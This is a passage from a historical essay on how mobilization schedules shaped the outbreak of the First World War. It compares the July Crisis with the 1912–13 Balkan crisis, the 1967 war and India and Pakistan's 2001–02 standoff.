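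Joffre passed this policy on to the army. When the government lifted the ten-kilometre limit on 2 August, he told his commanders that Germany must bear the entire responsibility for starting hostilities. They could repel an attack but must not provoke one or cross the frontier. Germany declared war on France the next day, and Poincaré noted that "never has a declaration of war been greeted with such satisfaction".

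On 30 July the French gave Russia more devious advice, urging it to announce that it was slowing its military preparations for the sake of peace while in fact continuing them. Trachtenberg's evidence is a telegram to Sazonov from Alexander Izvolsky, the Russian ambassador in Paris, so this account depends on Izvolsky having reported the advice accurately. France's own ten-kilometre order was a real restriction that left French ground exposed, but under this advice Russia would only have pretended to hold back.

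Russia began sending out its general mobilization order that evening, within hours of the advice. Van Evera recounts that the German ambassador brought one of the red mobilization posters to the Russian Foreign Ministry the next morning.

Some French officers welcomed the prospect of war. General Édouard de Castelnau, the army's second most senior officer, wrote on 30 July that "from a strategic point of view we would never find a better occasion". But the French government's wish to appear innocent is weak evidence that it wanted war, because, as Trachtenberg points out, any government on the brink of war would try to put its opponent in the wrong, whatever its underlying policy. The same caution applies to Bethmann's efforts to blame Russia.

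### Two mobilization orders on 1 August

The French mobilization order left Paris at 3.55 p.m. on 1 August, according to Foch. The army newspaper *Bulletin des armées de la République* rounds this to four o'clock in its summary from that month, *Résumé des événements depuis l'ordre de mobilisation*. The Kaiser signed the German order at about 5 p.m. in Berlin, which was about 4 p.m. in Paris. The two governments acted within minutes of each other, and neither was responding to the other's order.

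Foch nevertheless writes that France mobilized in response to Germany's declaration of war on Russia, which Germany did not deliver until that evening. France already knew about the German "imminent danger" proclamation and the ultimatums of 31 July. Van Evera argues that France had held back full mobilization until Germany took the blame by issuing them.

The French government officially maintained that "mobilization is not war", according to the Musée du Génie, a museum of military engineering. This was more accurate for France than for Germany. In his secret instructions of 2 August, Joffre said that he would begin a general offensive only when his forces had assembled, so the French army could mobilize and then wait.

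Joffre also had some choice about where his army assembled. According to *French Review of the War*, an official account of the opening campaign, the staff had allowed for a variation in the transport plan, and on 2 August he shifted the concentration north to meet the German advance through Belgium. This was a much smaller change than the Kaiser's idea of sending the whole German army east, but it shows that railways could redirect troops if planners had prepared for it.

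### The British fleet gets ready

The British fleet was already together when the crisis became serious, because it had just held a test mobilization and then exercises. It was due to disperse, but on 26 July the Admiralty told the main fleet to stay together. Edmonds dates the order to 27 July, when it became public. At 5 p.m. on 28 July the First Fleet, which had full crews even in peacetime, received orders to go to its preliminary war station in the north.

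The British government put its precautionary measures into force at 2 p.m. on 29 July, and the Admiralty sent its ships a "warning telegram" telling them to prepare for war. The army recalled men on leave and manned the coast defences. Officials were following the government's "War Book", first issued in 1912, which listed what each department had to do once the Foreign Office gave notice that war was possible.

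These measures did not commit Britain to fight. From its northern station, the First Fleet could protect the coast and control the exit from the North Sea while Grey kept trying to mediate. It did not have to attack first to be useful, and it could hold its position for weeks.

The fleet also let Britain make a conditional promise before it had ordered its army to mobilize. On 2 August the government assured the French ambassador that the navy would protect France's coasts and shipping if German warships came through the North Sea or into the Channel to attack them. Germany could avoid a clash at sea by keeping its ships away.

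### The Expeditionary Force's timetable

No agreement required Britain to send troops to France, but the two countries' general staffs had worked out a scheme to send up to six infantry divisions, a cavalry division and a cavalry brigade, which together made up the British Expeditionary Force. The force would assemble between Avesnes and Le Cateau in northern France and be ready to advance on the fifteenth day after the mobilization order. The scheme assumed that Britain and France would mobilize on the same day.

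The railway plan was recent. Phillips writes in *Henry Wilson and the role of civil-military cooperation* that General Henry Wilson found no timetable when he became Director of Military Operations in August 1910. The government had banned the army from discussing the subject with railway companies. Wilson persuaded the war secretary, Richard Haldane, to lift the ban in January 1911.

Most of the troops would sail from Southampton, whose docks belonged to the London and South-Western Railway, so that company coordinated the plan. Its staff worked back from the time each train had to reach the docks to the time it had to enter their network. The neighbouring company then did the same for its part of the journey, back towards the station where the soldiers would board. In December 1913 Wilson reported that changes to the size or make-up of units took four months to fit into the timetable. Each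 unit had to leave on time, even if it had not finished preparing.

When France mobilized, the British staff wanted to get the first parties ready and secure the railways to the ports. Some of the part-time Territorial troops assigned to guard those lines were about to leave for summer camp. The government at first refused to cancel their training because it thought cancelling would look as threatening as mobilization. It changed its mind on 2 August, and at 4 p.m. on 4 August, three days after France, it ordered the army to mobilize.

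Ministers and senior officers met on 5 and 6 August to decide what to do with the army. Sir John French, who was to command the force, suggested sending it to Antwerp. Douglas Haig, one of his corps commanders, proposed waiting two or three months while Britain built up its strength. Antwerp was impractical because the river leading to it ran partly through Dutch territory, and nobody had surveyed the port thoroughly or drawn up railway timetables from it. Wilson had made sure that his scheme was the only one ready.

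Britain, like Germany, had only one current plan, but that did not settle whether or when it would fight. Phillips stresses that the Cabinet made those decisions for political reasons. Those at the meetings also cut the first contingent to four infantry divisions and the cavalry, and kept two divisions at home for the time being, partly in case of a German landing.

Once the British government had chosen a plan, it was reluctant to make changes. Joffre asked for at least one division to come early, but the new war secretary, Lord Kitchener, refused because altering the transport plan would cause confusion and ultimately more delay. The Cabinet did postpone the main embarkation until 9 August, because mobilization had caught Territorial units on their way to camp just after a bank holiday.

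The railways then performed well. Edmonds counts 1,800 special trains across Britain and Ireland in the five busiest days. On the busiest day, 80 of them reached Southampton docks, carrying the equivalent of a division. Phillips repeats a claim that 350 trains reached Southampton in 45 hours, when the target was 60 hours. If the daily maximum was 80, that claim cannot be right, because 350 trains would have needed more than four days.

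### What the Channel changed

Sir John French reported that his force had practically finished assembling on the evening of 21 August, in a dispatch reprinted in The New York Times' *Current History of the European War* (1915). If Britain had mobilized when France did, the force should have been ready on 16 August, about five days earlier. The later mobilization order accounts for three of those days, and postponing the embarkation probably accounts for most of the rest.

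*French Review of the War* lists the time the British needed to arrive among the reasons for the French defeats of late August. The delay held up joint operations, but French commanders had good reason to shift some of the blame, and four British divisions were a small addition to the French army. The Belgian defence of Liège also made up for some of the lost time. Edmonds estimates that it delayed the Germans by four or five days, though this is probably too high, because the last German fighting troops did not leave their trains in the west until 14 August. The British reached their place on the French left just before their first major battle, at Mons on 23 August.

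Edmonds writes that the British government thought it had gained more than it lost by waiting, because by 4 August the country was nearly united and neutral states were sympathetic. France could not count on those extra days if Germany mobilized first.

Geography explains much of this difference. A German army that started a day early might have marched 20 kilometres into France. Britain could mobilize its army late without losing territory, as long as its navy controlled the sea. But the Channel also slowed British help to France. Men, horses and guns had to travel by train to a port, cross by ship and board French trains in time to affect the first great battles. France therefore bore much of the military risk of Britain's delay.

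## Other mobilization crises: 1912–13, 1967 and 2001–02

In 1914 only a few days separated the first general mobilization from war. But armies have also prepared for war, waited and stood down. Austria-Hungary and Russia did so less than two years before the July Crisis, as did India and Pakistan in 2002. Israel called up its reserves in May 1967, waited two and a half weeks and then attacked.

| | Winter 1912–13 | May–June 1967 | 2001–02 |
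|---|---|---|---|
| Forces | Austria-Hungary: 60,000 extra men in the south, and more in Galicia. Russia: a whole class of conscripts kept in service | Israel: about 250,000, mostly reservists. Egypt: 50,000 to 90,000 in Sinai | India: about 500,000. Pakistan: about 300,000 |
| Time to get ready | Almost none for Russia, whose extra men were already in barracks | Israel: two or three days. Egypt: about a week | India: nearly three weeks. Pakistan: about three days |
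| Time spent ready | About four months | About two and a half weeks | About ten months |
| Outcome | Both sides stood down | Israel attacked | Both sides withdrew |

### 1912–13: the mobilization the tsar called off

The First Balkan War broke out in October 1912, when Serbia and its allies attacked the Ottoman Empire. Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, where Serbia wanted a port, and Austria-Hungary was determined not to let them stay. Russia would not support Serbia's claim to Albanian territory. But according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, the Russian envoy in Belgrade, Nikolai Hartvig, exceeded his instructions and suggested that Russia would help Serbia in a war against Austria-Hungary.

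By 22 November the Russian army had telegrams ready for a partial mobilization. War Minister Sukhomlinov wanted to mobilize the Kiev district and part of the Warsaw district, and to prepare the Odessa district. Before the telegrams went out, Nicholas II called in his senior ministers. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister and finance minister, described the meeting in his memoirs, *Out of My Past*. The tsar explained that the measures concerned Austria-Hungary alone. Kokovtsov replied that Russia's opponents would answer a mobilization with war, whatever Russia called it. He and Sazonov also objected that Russia had not consulted France. Nicholas reluctantly cancelled the order.

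Kokovtsov proposed keeping the oldest class of conscripts in service for up to six months after they were due to go home, which he reckoned would enlarge the army by about a quarter. The men were already trained, equipped and with their regiments, so Russia did not have to call up reservists or clear the railways. The government could reverse the measure by letting the men leave, and the plan for general mobilization stayed intact. Kokovtsov was writing in exile and had a strong motive to present himself as the man who prevented a war, but his alternative did strengthen the army at much less risk than Sukhomlinov's plan.

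Austria-Hungary took similar half-measures. It reinforced its troops in Galicia, and on 7 December Emperor Franz Joseph agreed to expand two corps in Bosnia, Herzegovina and Dalmatia from 40,000 men to 100,000. He then refused to go further, although Conrad, who had just returned as chief of the General Staff, wanted more. On 24 December the governor of Bosnia, General Oskar Potiorek, asked to call up more reservists, but Foreign Minister Berchtold turned him down.

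Secrecy only partly worked. According to *The First World War*, Sazonov publicly denied that Russia had increased its forces in the western districts, but Austro-Hungarian military intelligence reported the increase. The Russian staff had been slower to notice Austria-Hungary's call-up.

Historians disagree about who restrained Vienna. In an interview published by Cambridge University Press, the historian John Röhl argues that Germany had already decided to support Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia, that a British warning deterred it on 8 December, and that the loss of German support then held Vienna back on 11 December. The head of the German Foreign Office, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, also boasted of having brought the Austrians to reason. But Berchtold kept refusing military measures for weeks afterwards, so the restraint probably came from him and the emperor as well as from Berlin.

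Early in 1913 Franz Joseph sent Prince Gottfried Hohenlohe, a former military attaché in St Petersburg, to the tsar with a personal letter. Mental Floss recounts that Hohenlohe suggested Austria-Hungary might cancel some of its preparations if Russia did the same. Meanwhile, a conference of ambassadors in London was settling the borders of the new Albanian state. In March Austria-Hungary agreed to reduce its forces in Galicia, and Russia agreed to release the conscripts it had kept back.

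Neither Russia nor Austria-Hungary had lost much by waiting, because neither expected an attack within days. Russia could even have gained by letting Austria-Hungary send troops to Serbia first, since that would have weakened the defence of Galicia. Sukhomlinov's order would probably have made waiting riskier by putting pressure on Austria-Hungary, and then Germany, to mobilize in return.

Many of the people involved remembered the peaceful outcome as a failure. The Viennese law professor Josef Redlich complained that the monarchy had "outplayed its role in Europe". Austria-Hungary then got its way twice in 1913 by openly threatening force, against Montenegro in May and Serbia in October, which suggested that threats worked better than waiting. Russia's retreat hardened ministers such as Krivoshein, and it may have encouraged the German belief in July 1914 that Russia was bluffing. The tsar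 had dismissed Kokovtsov, who had argued against partial mobilization in 1912, before the ministers discussed it again on 24 July.

### 1967: an army that could not stay mobilized

The crisis of May 1967 began with false Soviet reports that Israel was about to attack Syria. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) describes what followed. On 16 May Egypt asked the United Nations to remove its peacekeepers from the Sinai peninsula, and within a week it had moved between 50,000 and 80,000 troops there. Israel decided on a partial mobilization on 16 May and a total one on 19 May. On 22 May Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea.

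Both armies were therefore largely in place about two weeks before the war, but waiting was much harder on Israel. Nasser was using a regular army, and life in Egypt could go on without it. Israel had called up roughly a quarter of a million soldiers from a population of about 2.7 million, and most of them had left civilian jobs. The American strategist Thomas Schelling had described the problem a year earlier in *Arms and Influence* (passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria in 2026). Once mobilized, he wrote, Israel could not stay ready indefinitely, so it would have to choose between striking before the enemy had assembled and negotiating for both sides to stand down.

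*The Middle Eastern Crisis*, a CIA memorandum of 26 May 1967, also pointed out that Nasser could put Israel in an extremely difficult position simply by staying where he was. Israel would have to remain mobilized, which it could not do for long without harming its economy. But standing down unilaterally would have left the strait closed and an Egyptian army on the border. The analysts expected Israel to feel compelled to fight unless the United States and other powers reopened the strait.

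Each extra week of waiting did only modest harm to Israel's military prospects. Ginsburgh sent estimates to the White House on 3 June in *Who Would Win a War?* (1967). A week earlier, American analysts had expected Israel to drive the Egyptians back across the Suez Canal in seven to nine days. Egypt had since strengthened its positions and laid mines, so the drive might now take eight to ten days, with 5 to 10 per cent more Israeli casualties. Another week's delay might lengthen the campaign to as much as two weeks. After 11 June the balance would hold steady until the economic effects of mobilization began to weaken the army. Ginsburgh concluded that Israel's worries about delay were mainly political and diplomatic, though he admitted that an Israeli commander might be less confident.

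The first air strike mattered much more than a week's delay. In *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States* (1967), the CIA estimated that Israel could control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it attacked first. If Egypt attacked first, Israel would need two or three days and might lose up to half its air force. The Israeli military was confident of winning, but *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), a CIA memorandum of 3 June, reported that the military was increasingly nervous about the losses victory would involve and about an Egyptian strike on Israel's cities or airfields.

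Israel attacked on the morning of 5 June 1967 and destroyed about 80 per cent of the warplanes of Egypt, Syria and Jordan on the ground. Four days earlier, the head of its intelligence service, Meir Amit, had told the CIA's director, Richard Helms, that Israel had lost the "moment of surprise" by failing to strike early the week before. A CIA (1967) memorandum declassified in March 2026 records the conversation. Amit was too pessimistic, because although everyone could see that Israel had mobilized, its aircraft could take off without any further call-up or troop trains to warn Egypt of the date. Helms noted that Israel could strike with little or no warning.

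### Did Israel expect an attack?

In its official decision for war, the Israeli government stated that the Egyptian, Syrian and Jordanian armies had deployed for an attack that threatened Israel's existence. Moshe Ya'alon, a former Israeli chief of staff and defence minister, defends this view in *The Six Day War* (2018). He stresses that the country was only 14 kilometres wide at its narrowest point and that its leaders had repeatedly tried diplomacy first.

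Israel's fear of an Egyptian attack was most justified in late May. On 25 May Prime Minister Levi Eshkol warned his foreign minister, Abba Eban, who was in Washington, that an attack could be imminent. The next day Egyptian jets flew over Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona for the second time in ten days. General Ezer Weizman told Eshkol that Egypt might send at least 40 aircraft to bomb the reactor, possibly that night. Avner Cohen, who gives this account in the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* (2017), says Israel was frightened enough to assemble its first crude nuclear devices during the crisis.

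American officials were sceptical of the Israeli warning. In *Your Conversation with the Israeli Foreign Minister*, Rusk (1967) told President Lyndon Johnson on 26 May that US intelligence did not confirm it. Yet Cohen writes that historians now widely believe Egypt had planned an air attack for the morning of 27 May and that Nasser cancelled it after American and Soviet warnings. The evidence comes from Egyptian memoirs and interviews, because the Egyptian records are still closed. Kurtulus prefers the historian Roland Popp's work, which disputes that the threat was real. The Egyptian accounts make a cancelled plan plausible, but it remains unproven.

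By early June there was less reason to expect an Egyptian attack. Kurtulus argues that the most acute phase of the crisis had ended on 23 May, when the Israeli cabinet postponed action and sent Eban abroad. Egypt had almost stopped moving troops into Sinai, and its strongest armoured division was in defensive positions well back from the border. Egypt's vice president was due in Washington on 7 June. The CIA had already judged it "highly unlikely" that Nasser would seek a military showdown.

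Kurtulus concludes that the war was not preemptive, partly because he thinks Israel's aircraft were not vulnerable to an Arab attack. That part of his argument is weak, since the CIA thought Israel could lose half its air force. His argument about timing is stronger. Israel had much to gain by striking first, but there is little evidence that it expected an attack in the days after 5 June. It fought mainly because the strait was still closed, its reservists could not stay away from work indefinitely, and it believed its position would get worse.

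Diplomacy won some time. Eshkol said after the war that he would have urged the cabinet to fight earlier if Johnson had not written to him and promised to organize an international effort to reopen the strait. But the United States found little support for the plan. Waiting made sense to Israel only while it thought someone else might reopen the strait before Israel had to send its reservists home.

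### 2001–02: three weeks to reach the border

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in New Delhi. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan and demanded that Pakistan ban them, hand over twenty named men and stop militants from crossing into Indian-held Kashmir. On 18 December it backed these demands with Operation Parakram, its largest military deployment since the 1971 war, according to *An Overview and Assessment of the Indian Army's Cold Start Strategy* (Ladwig 2008).

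India had seven "holding corps" near the border to stop an invasion. Its main attacking forces were three large armoured "strike corps" based far to the rear, at Mathura, Ambala and Bhopal, and they needed nearly three weeks to reach the border area. Most of this was concentration rather than mobilization, because the troops were professional soldiers already in uniform. Pakistan had most of its army close to the border and could take up its wartime positions within 72 hours. Its intelligence agencies also watched the three strike corps closely, and it was hard to hide where such large columns were going.

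The delay gave other governments time to intervene. The United States was fighting in Afghanistan from bases in Pakistan and did not want Pakistan to move troops from the Afghan border to face India. American and British officials urged India to hold back. On 12 January 2002 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, denounced terrorism carried out in the name of Kashmir and promised to crack down on militants. Ladwig writes that the strike corps reached the border only after this speech had weakened India's case for attacking. Three weeks from 18 December was 8 January, so the last units probably arrived at about the same time as the speech.

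The slow deployment was only one of the things that prevented a war. India's army was in position for months afterwards, yet India did not invade even in May 2002, when another attack, this time near Jammu, brought it close to war with Pakistan again. By then all three Indian strike corps were in the Rajasthan desert, where a deep advance might have provoked Pakistan to use nuclear weapons. The government had also never told the army what an attack was supposed to achieve.

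India quietly withdrew its troops after ten months. The deployment had cost an estimated $2 billion. India's leaders called the operation a success because it had pushed Pakistan and the United States to act against militants. A former army chief, Shankar Roychowdhury, called it a "pointless gesture", and critics pointed out that Pakistan had not handed over the wanted men and that attacks in Kashmir continued.

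### Cold Start and Pakistan's response

The Indian army blamed its slowness for much of the failure and announced a new doctrine, Cold Start, in April 2004. It would replace its three strike corps with eight division-sized battle groups, each combining tanks, infantry and artillery, with air support. The groups would start closer to the border, and three to five of them would enter Pakistan within 72 to 96 hours of the order, while the defensive divisions were still taking up their positions.

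The battle groups would advance only 50 to 80 kilometres. India could then use the captured land in negotiations, and its planners hoped that such a shallow attack would not provoke a nuclear response, because it would not threaten Pakistan's survival. Eight units would also be harder to watch than three, which would lengthen Pakistan's detection delay. Above all, India would be able to attack before other governments could stop it.

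Some supporters of Cold Start also wanted to limit the role of India's own politicians. They thought the long deployment of 2001–02 had given the government time to lose its nerve, and that a faster start would force it to choose its aims beforehand and leave it little chance to call off the attack. General Waldersee had seen a similar benefit in Germany's single war plan. Cold Start also resembled the German attack on Liège, because the first troops would cross the border before the rest of the army was ready.

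Ladwig (2007), in *A Cold Start for Hot Wars?*, warned that India's Cold Start doctrine could turn a crisis into a nuclear war despite the Indian army's intentions. Pakistan would have only a few days to decide whether India planned a shallow attack or something larger, so it would have a strong reason to deploy at the first sign of movement.

India had looked for a way to attack without provoking nuclear use. Pakistan responded by practising faster mobilization and developing short-range nuclear weapons to use against advancing troops, which made nuclear use easier early in a war. In 2011 it first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, similar to the depth of the planned Indian advance. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* criticizes Pakistan's response because India had not actively put Cold Start into practice. It also warns that Pakistan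 may find it extremely difficult to rule out an accidental or unauthorized launch of such weapons.

It is unclear how far India ever adopted the plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) found that the army still emphasized large conventional offensives, which in several crises had left governments to choose between a major war and no action. India has since relied more on standing forces. In May 2025 it responded to an attack on tourists in Kashmir with missiles and aircraft, without needing to move its strike corps first. India and Pakistan fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

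### The cost of holding readiness

Austria-Hungary, Russia, India and Pakistan all reversed their preparations, even after months of tension, partly because they were able to wait. Russia in 1912 only had to retain and feed soldiers who were already serving, and India could leave a professional army on the border while its civilian economy kept working. Israel, which mobilized faster than any of them, had the most trouble staying mobilized.

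Cost explains only part of the difference. Israel could expect to win quickly if it destroyed Egypt's aircraft on the ground, while India faced a nuclear-armed opponent. The terms for standing down also mattered. Austria-Hungary and Russia reduced their forces together in 1913, but Israel would have had to send its reservists home while Egypt kept its army in Sinai and its control of the strait.

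## Did mobilization schedules cause the war?

Austria-Hungary and Russia armed against each other for months in 1912–13 and then stood down. In July 1914 they armed over Serbia again, and within ten days five great powers were at war. Historians have disagreed about why ever since, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived.

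Mobilization schedules did not force any government to fight, but they left diplomats very little time. Germany's only war plan also turned a quarrel over Serbia into an invasion of Belgium and France. How much these effects mattered depends on what the governments wanted, and the main explanations differ on that.

### War by timetable

The best-known argument that mobilization schedules caused the war takes its name from A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969). In Taylor's account, no government had planned a European war for that summer. Each relied on the threat of rapid mobilization to make its opponents back down, and when the threats failed, the mobilization plans led to war. Taylor treated Germany as a special case because its army, unlike the others, could not mobilize and wait behind its own frontiers. Barbara Tuchman had told a similar story in *The Guns of August* (1962), in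 which heads of state try to back away from war but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

This version suited the politicians who had been in office. David Lloyd George, a minister in 1914 and later prime minister, wrote that the nations had "slithered over the brink". In the forum with Jervis and colleagues, Stephen Schuker adds that it suited American Cold War strategists, who feared that a crisis with the Soviet Union might escalate beyond control in the same way. The US government helped pay for a simulation in which participants played the leaders of 1914. The researchers concluded that, rationally, the war should not have broken out.

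The decisions of the last week of the crisis do not fit the timetable argument well, because in every capital the monarch or the ministers made the final decision, even when a general told them they had no choice. Nicholas II cancelled general mobilization on 29 July while clerks were typing the telegrams. According to Schuker, when the chief of staff insisted that nobody could stop the process, the tsar answered, "stop it all the same". Kaiser Wilhelm held his troops back from Luxembourg on 1 August, and Moltke had to obey. The French cabinet waited most of a day after Joffre's warning before it called up the reservists.

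The comparison with 1912–13 is also a problem for Taylor's argument. Russia and Austria-Hungary had much the same railways and reserve systems in both crises, so these alone cannot explain why only the 1914 crisis ended in war. But the plans had become more dangerous by 1914. In the spring of 1913, Russia approved the Period Preparatory to War, and Moltke stopped updating the plan for sending most of the German army east.

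The timetable argument is strongest when it addresses the options that the plans left out. In July 1914 Russia had no workable way to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, and Germany had no current plan for fighting Russia alone. Staff officers had left these gaps in peacetime, and governments could not fill them quickly during the crisis. A government could still have waited, as Russia could have done on 30 July.

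### Mutual alarm

Thomas Schelling focused more on the fears the plans created than on their rigidity. In the passages of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reproduces, he argues that the most dangerous confrontation arises when both sides believe that moving first would bring victory and moving second would bring defeat. Such a confrontation is dangerous even if neither side wants war, as long as each suspects that the other is about to move.

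Schelling thought the mobilization system of 1914 encouraged such suspicions because a country took the same steps to prepare for a war as to launch one, so a neighbour could not easily tell a precaution from an attack. Stopping halfway was also risky. Schelling compared it to sending bombers into the air on a warning and then recalling them. The bombers would return short of fuel and with tired crews, less ready than if they had never taken off.

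To show how much geography mattered, Schelling imagined the powers of 1914 as islands, each separated from its worst enemy by a hundred miles of rough water. A defender could sink the invader's troopships as they crossed, so even an aggressor would do better to goad its opponent into attacking first. Britain's actual position was close to this, which is why it could wait.

Mutual alarm describes the generals of 1914 better than it describes their governments. A government that believed it would lose by being slow should have mobilized as soon as it could, but Bethmann waited for Russia to go first, and the French cabinet wanted Germany to take the blame. Bethmann valued British neutrality and support from the Social Democrats more than a short head start, and Schuker compares his approach to a "second-strike strategy". Even some soldiers were relaxed about timing. Van Evera quotes Falkenhayn,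 the Prussian war minister, as saying that German mobilization could follow Russia's by two or three days because Germany would still finish sooner, although Falkenhayn pressed for speed at other moments.

### The cult of the offensive

Van Evera argues that a state's incentive to move first depends on how secretly it can begin, how far a secret start would change the balance of forces, and how much territory it could then take or hold. If any of these is zero, the state has no reason to move first.

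Van Evera thinks that Europeans badly overestimated how much territory an early start could win. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence, yet armies across Europe had adopted what he calls a "cult of the offensive". Foch even argued that better guns helped the attacker, but he ignored that defenders could shoot from trenches while attackers had to cross open ground. He calculated that 2,000 men attacking 1,000 would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders if everyone fired once a minute, and 10,000 more if everyone fired ten times a minute, but the ratio is two to one in both cases.

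This belief helps explain the language leaders used. The Russian minister Krivoshein warned that delay would mean "certain catastrophe". Bethmann thought that if Germany fell behind Russia in mobilizing, East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, would be at Russia's mercy.

Moving first offered a much smaller head start than such fears suggest. Van Evera estimates that governments detected most major secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days, so a state could gain at most two to four days. Detection could take longer, and in one of his own examples Germany needed up to two days to be sure of Russia's preliminary measures. Even so, governments tried to gain the time. Van Evera examines five steps that might have been preemptive and finds that governments tried to hide four of them: Russia's preliminary measures, its general mobilization,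 France's preliminary measures and Germany's planned attack on Liège. Russia announced the fifth, its partial mobilization, openly. He concludes that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure".

Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), traces the belief to the armies themselves. An army that attacks can plan its campaign in advance, and an offensive doctrine helps it argue for more money, prestige and independence from civilians. Snyder finds that this bias took different forms. French officers used the offensive to defend a professional army against politicians who preferred reservists, while the Russian staff planned more attacks than its forces could support. Schedule 19, which included attacks on both Germany and Austria-Hungary, is a good example.

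Scott Sagan replied in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. If Russia had only defended its own border, Germany could have used nearly its whole army against France. If Germany had done the same, Russia could have concentrated on Austria-Hungary. The Franco-Russian military talks support Sagan, because France pressed Russia to attack in the first weeks of a war to relieve the pressure on France. But alliances do not explain every offensive. Conrad's attack on Serbia took troops away from the Russian front, where his German allies wanted them.

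Keir Lieber makes a more basic criticism in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007). He argues that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway because they sought to dominate Europe. On his account, neither an illusion of easy victory nor a spiral of fear that nobody wanted led them into war. Trachtenberg cites research by the historian Stig Förster that supports part of this argument. Some prewar General Staff studies had concluded that destroying the French army as Schlieffen intended was "absolutely unachievable".

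Lieber's evidence weakens the claim that Germany's generals thought attacking was easy. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they thought a few days could matter, because a commander who expects a hard campaign has good reason to want every advantage. Moltke, for example, was pessimistic about the war and still worried about losing time to Russia.

### What the leaders knew

Marc Trachtenberg has made perhaps the fullest case against the idea that governments lost control, in his 1991 essay *The Coming of the First World War* and again in the forum with Jervis and colleagues. Schuker summarizes the essay as showing that civilian leaders acted for reasons of high policy and did not give in to military technicalities in any of the countries involved.

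Trachtenberg's argument rests on the fact that all the general staffs understood that Germany's plan would fail if Russia got ready too soon. Russian leaders therefore knew that their preparations might provoke Germany to act, and that events would then move quickly. Sazonov knew the risk of war when he persuaded the tsar to order general mobilization.

Russia's leaders had been warned that mobilization would mean war. Boisdeffre told Alexander III so in 1892, Kokovtsov told Nicholas II in 1912, and Bethmann sent Sazonov much the same warning on 29 July 1914.

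Some leaders nevertheless misunderstood important details. Van Evera reports the historian Luigi Albertini's view that Sazonov thought Russia could mobilize without Germany learning of it immediately. Sazonov seems not to have known that the army would put up red posters in the streets. In Germany the gap in knowledge was more serious. In his lecture notes *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, Van Evera cites the historians Ernest May and Samuel Williamson for the claim that Bethmann did not learn of the planned surprise attack on Liège until 31 July.

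Trachtenberg is right that leaders generally knew mobilization would probably lead to war, but some did not know how few days they would have before the fighting began. A government that thinks it can mobilize and negotiate for two weeks will order mobilization more readily than one that expects fighting in three days. Nicholas II, who promised the Kaiser that his troops would not attack while talks continued, was counting on time that the German plan did not allow.

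### Grey's late mediation

Russia's general mobilization may have brought on the German ultimatum and so destroyed a settlement that was about to succeed. Trachtenberg calls this argument "largely correct" but adds that the governments had become interested in a settlement only because war now looked likely. Bethmann, for example, appealed to Vienna on 30 July only after Russia's partial mobilization and the bad news from London.

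British policy changed late too. Sir Edward Grey had already suggested a conference of ambassadors, but on 29 July he went further and told the German ambassador that Britain would probably intervene if a continental war broke out. He also said that if the powers accepted mediation, he could obtain "every possible satisfaction" for Austria-Hungary, including the punishment of Serbia with Russia's consent.

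Two days later Grey went further, saying he would support any reasonable German proposal in Paris and St Petersburg. If France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. He was offering to let Britain's partners fight without British help, which gave both alliances a strong reason to compromise.

Albertini thought Grey's message was wise and skilful diplomacy that came six or seven days too late. Grey had probably not even drafted it when Berlin heard of Russia's general mobilization. Trachtenberg thinks part of the tragedy of 1914 was that Russia moved too quickly militarily and Britain too slowly politically, while Germany showed no real interest in a settlement until the very end.

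The other governments might not have taken Grey's offer seriously if he had made it on 24 July. Schelling similarly writes that danger can be useful: a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if the risk of capsizing makes the passengers more careful.

Military preparations can push a rival toward negotiation or toward war. The rival may decide that the other side is serious and seek terms, or decide that the other side is so hostile that it should fight now, before its own position gets worse. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann felt both pressures on the night of 29–30 July and that nobody could have known in advance which would prove stronger.

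More time would have helped only if someone had found terms that both Vienna and St Petersburg could accept. Grey's wording did not specify how to punish Serbia while keeping it independent, and Berchtold had refused to compromise. But there was still time to negotiate, because Austria-Hungary's main attack on Serbia was nearly two weeks away.

### How much did Germany want war?

Trachtenberg's two critics in the forum agree with him that mobilization schedules did not force leaders into war. They disagree about what did cause it, and both put the main responsibility on Germany.

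Their argument builds on Fritz Fischer, the German historian whose books of the 1960s turned the debate towards German aims. Fischer stressed a meeting on 8 December 1912 at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and should come "the sooner, the better". The navy asked for an eighteen-month delay to widen the Kiel Canal for its newest battleships. This request was not a decision to start a war when the delay ended, though the timing looks suspicious because the eighteen months ran out in June 1914. According to Schuker, Bethmann was not there, and Fischer himself accurately reported that the result was "pretty well zero".

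Fischer claimed that Bethmann then came round to an energetic pro-war policy and wanted to prepare the nation psychologically. Trachtenberg checked the document Fischer cited for the psychological preparation, a memorandum of 14 December. In it, Bethmann called the military's proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and insisted that the public hear nothing about them, which is close to the opposite of Fischer's claim. Schuker concedes that Fischer chose his words badly but thinks the correction makes little difference, because Bethmann had by then become accustomed to the prospect of war.

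Fischer also quoted Bethmann as telling the Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia's mobilization was not comparable with those of the western powers and that Russia did not want war. Bethmann must have been talking about Russia's partial mobilization, because Berlin had not yet heard of the order for general mobilization. His remark is therefore not evidence that Berlin had nothing to fear from the general mobilization.

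Dale Copeland also argues for German intent, but from how each government ranked the possible outcomes. He contrasts his own ranking for Germany with the one he thinks Trachtenberg's argument implies.

| Germany's preference | Trachtenberg, as Copeland reads him | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Local war in the Balkans | Continental war with allied support |
| Next | Negotiated peace | Local war in the Balkans |
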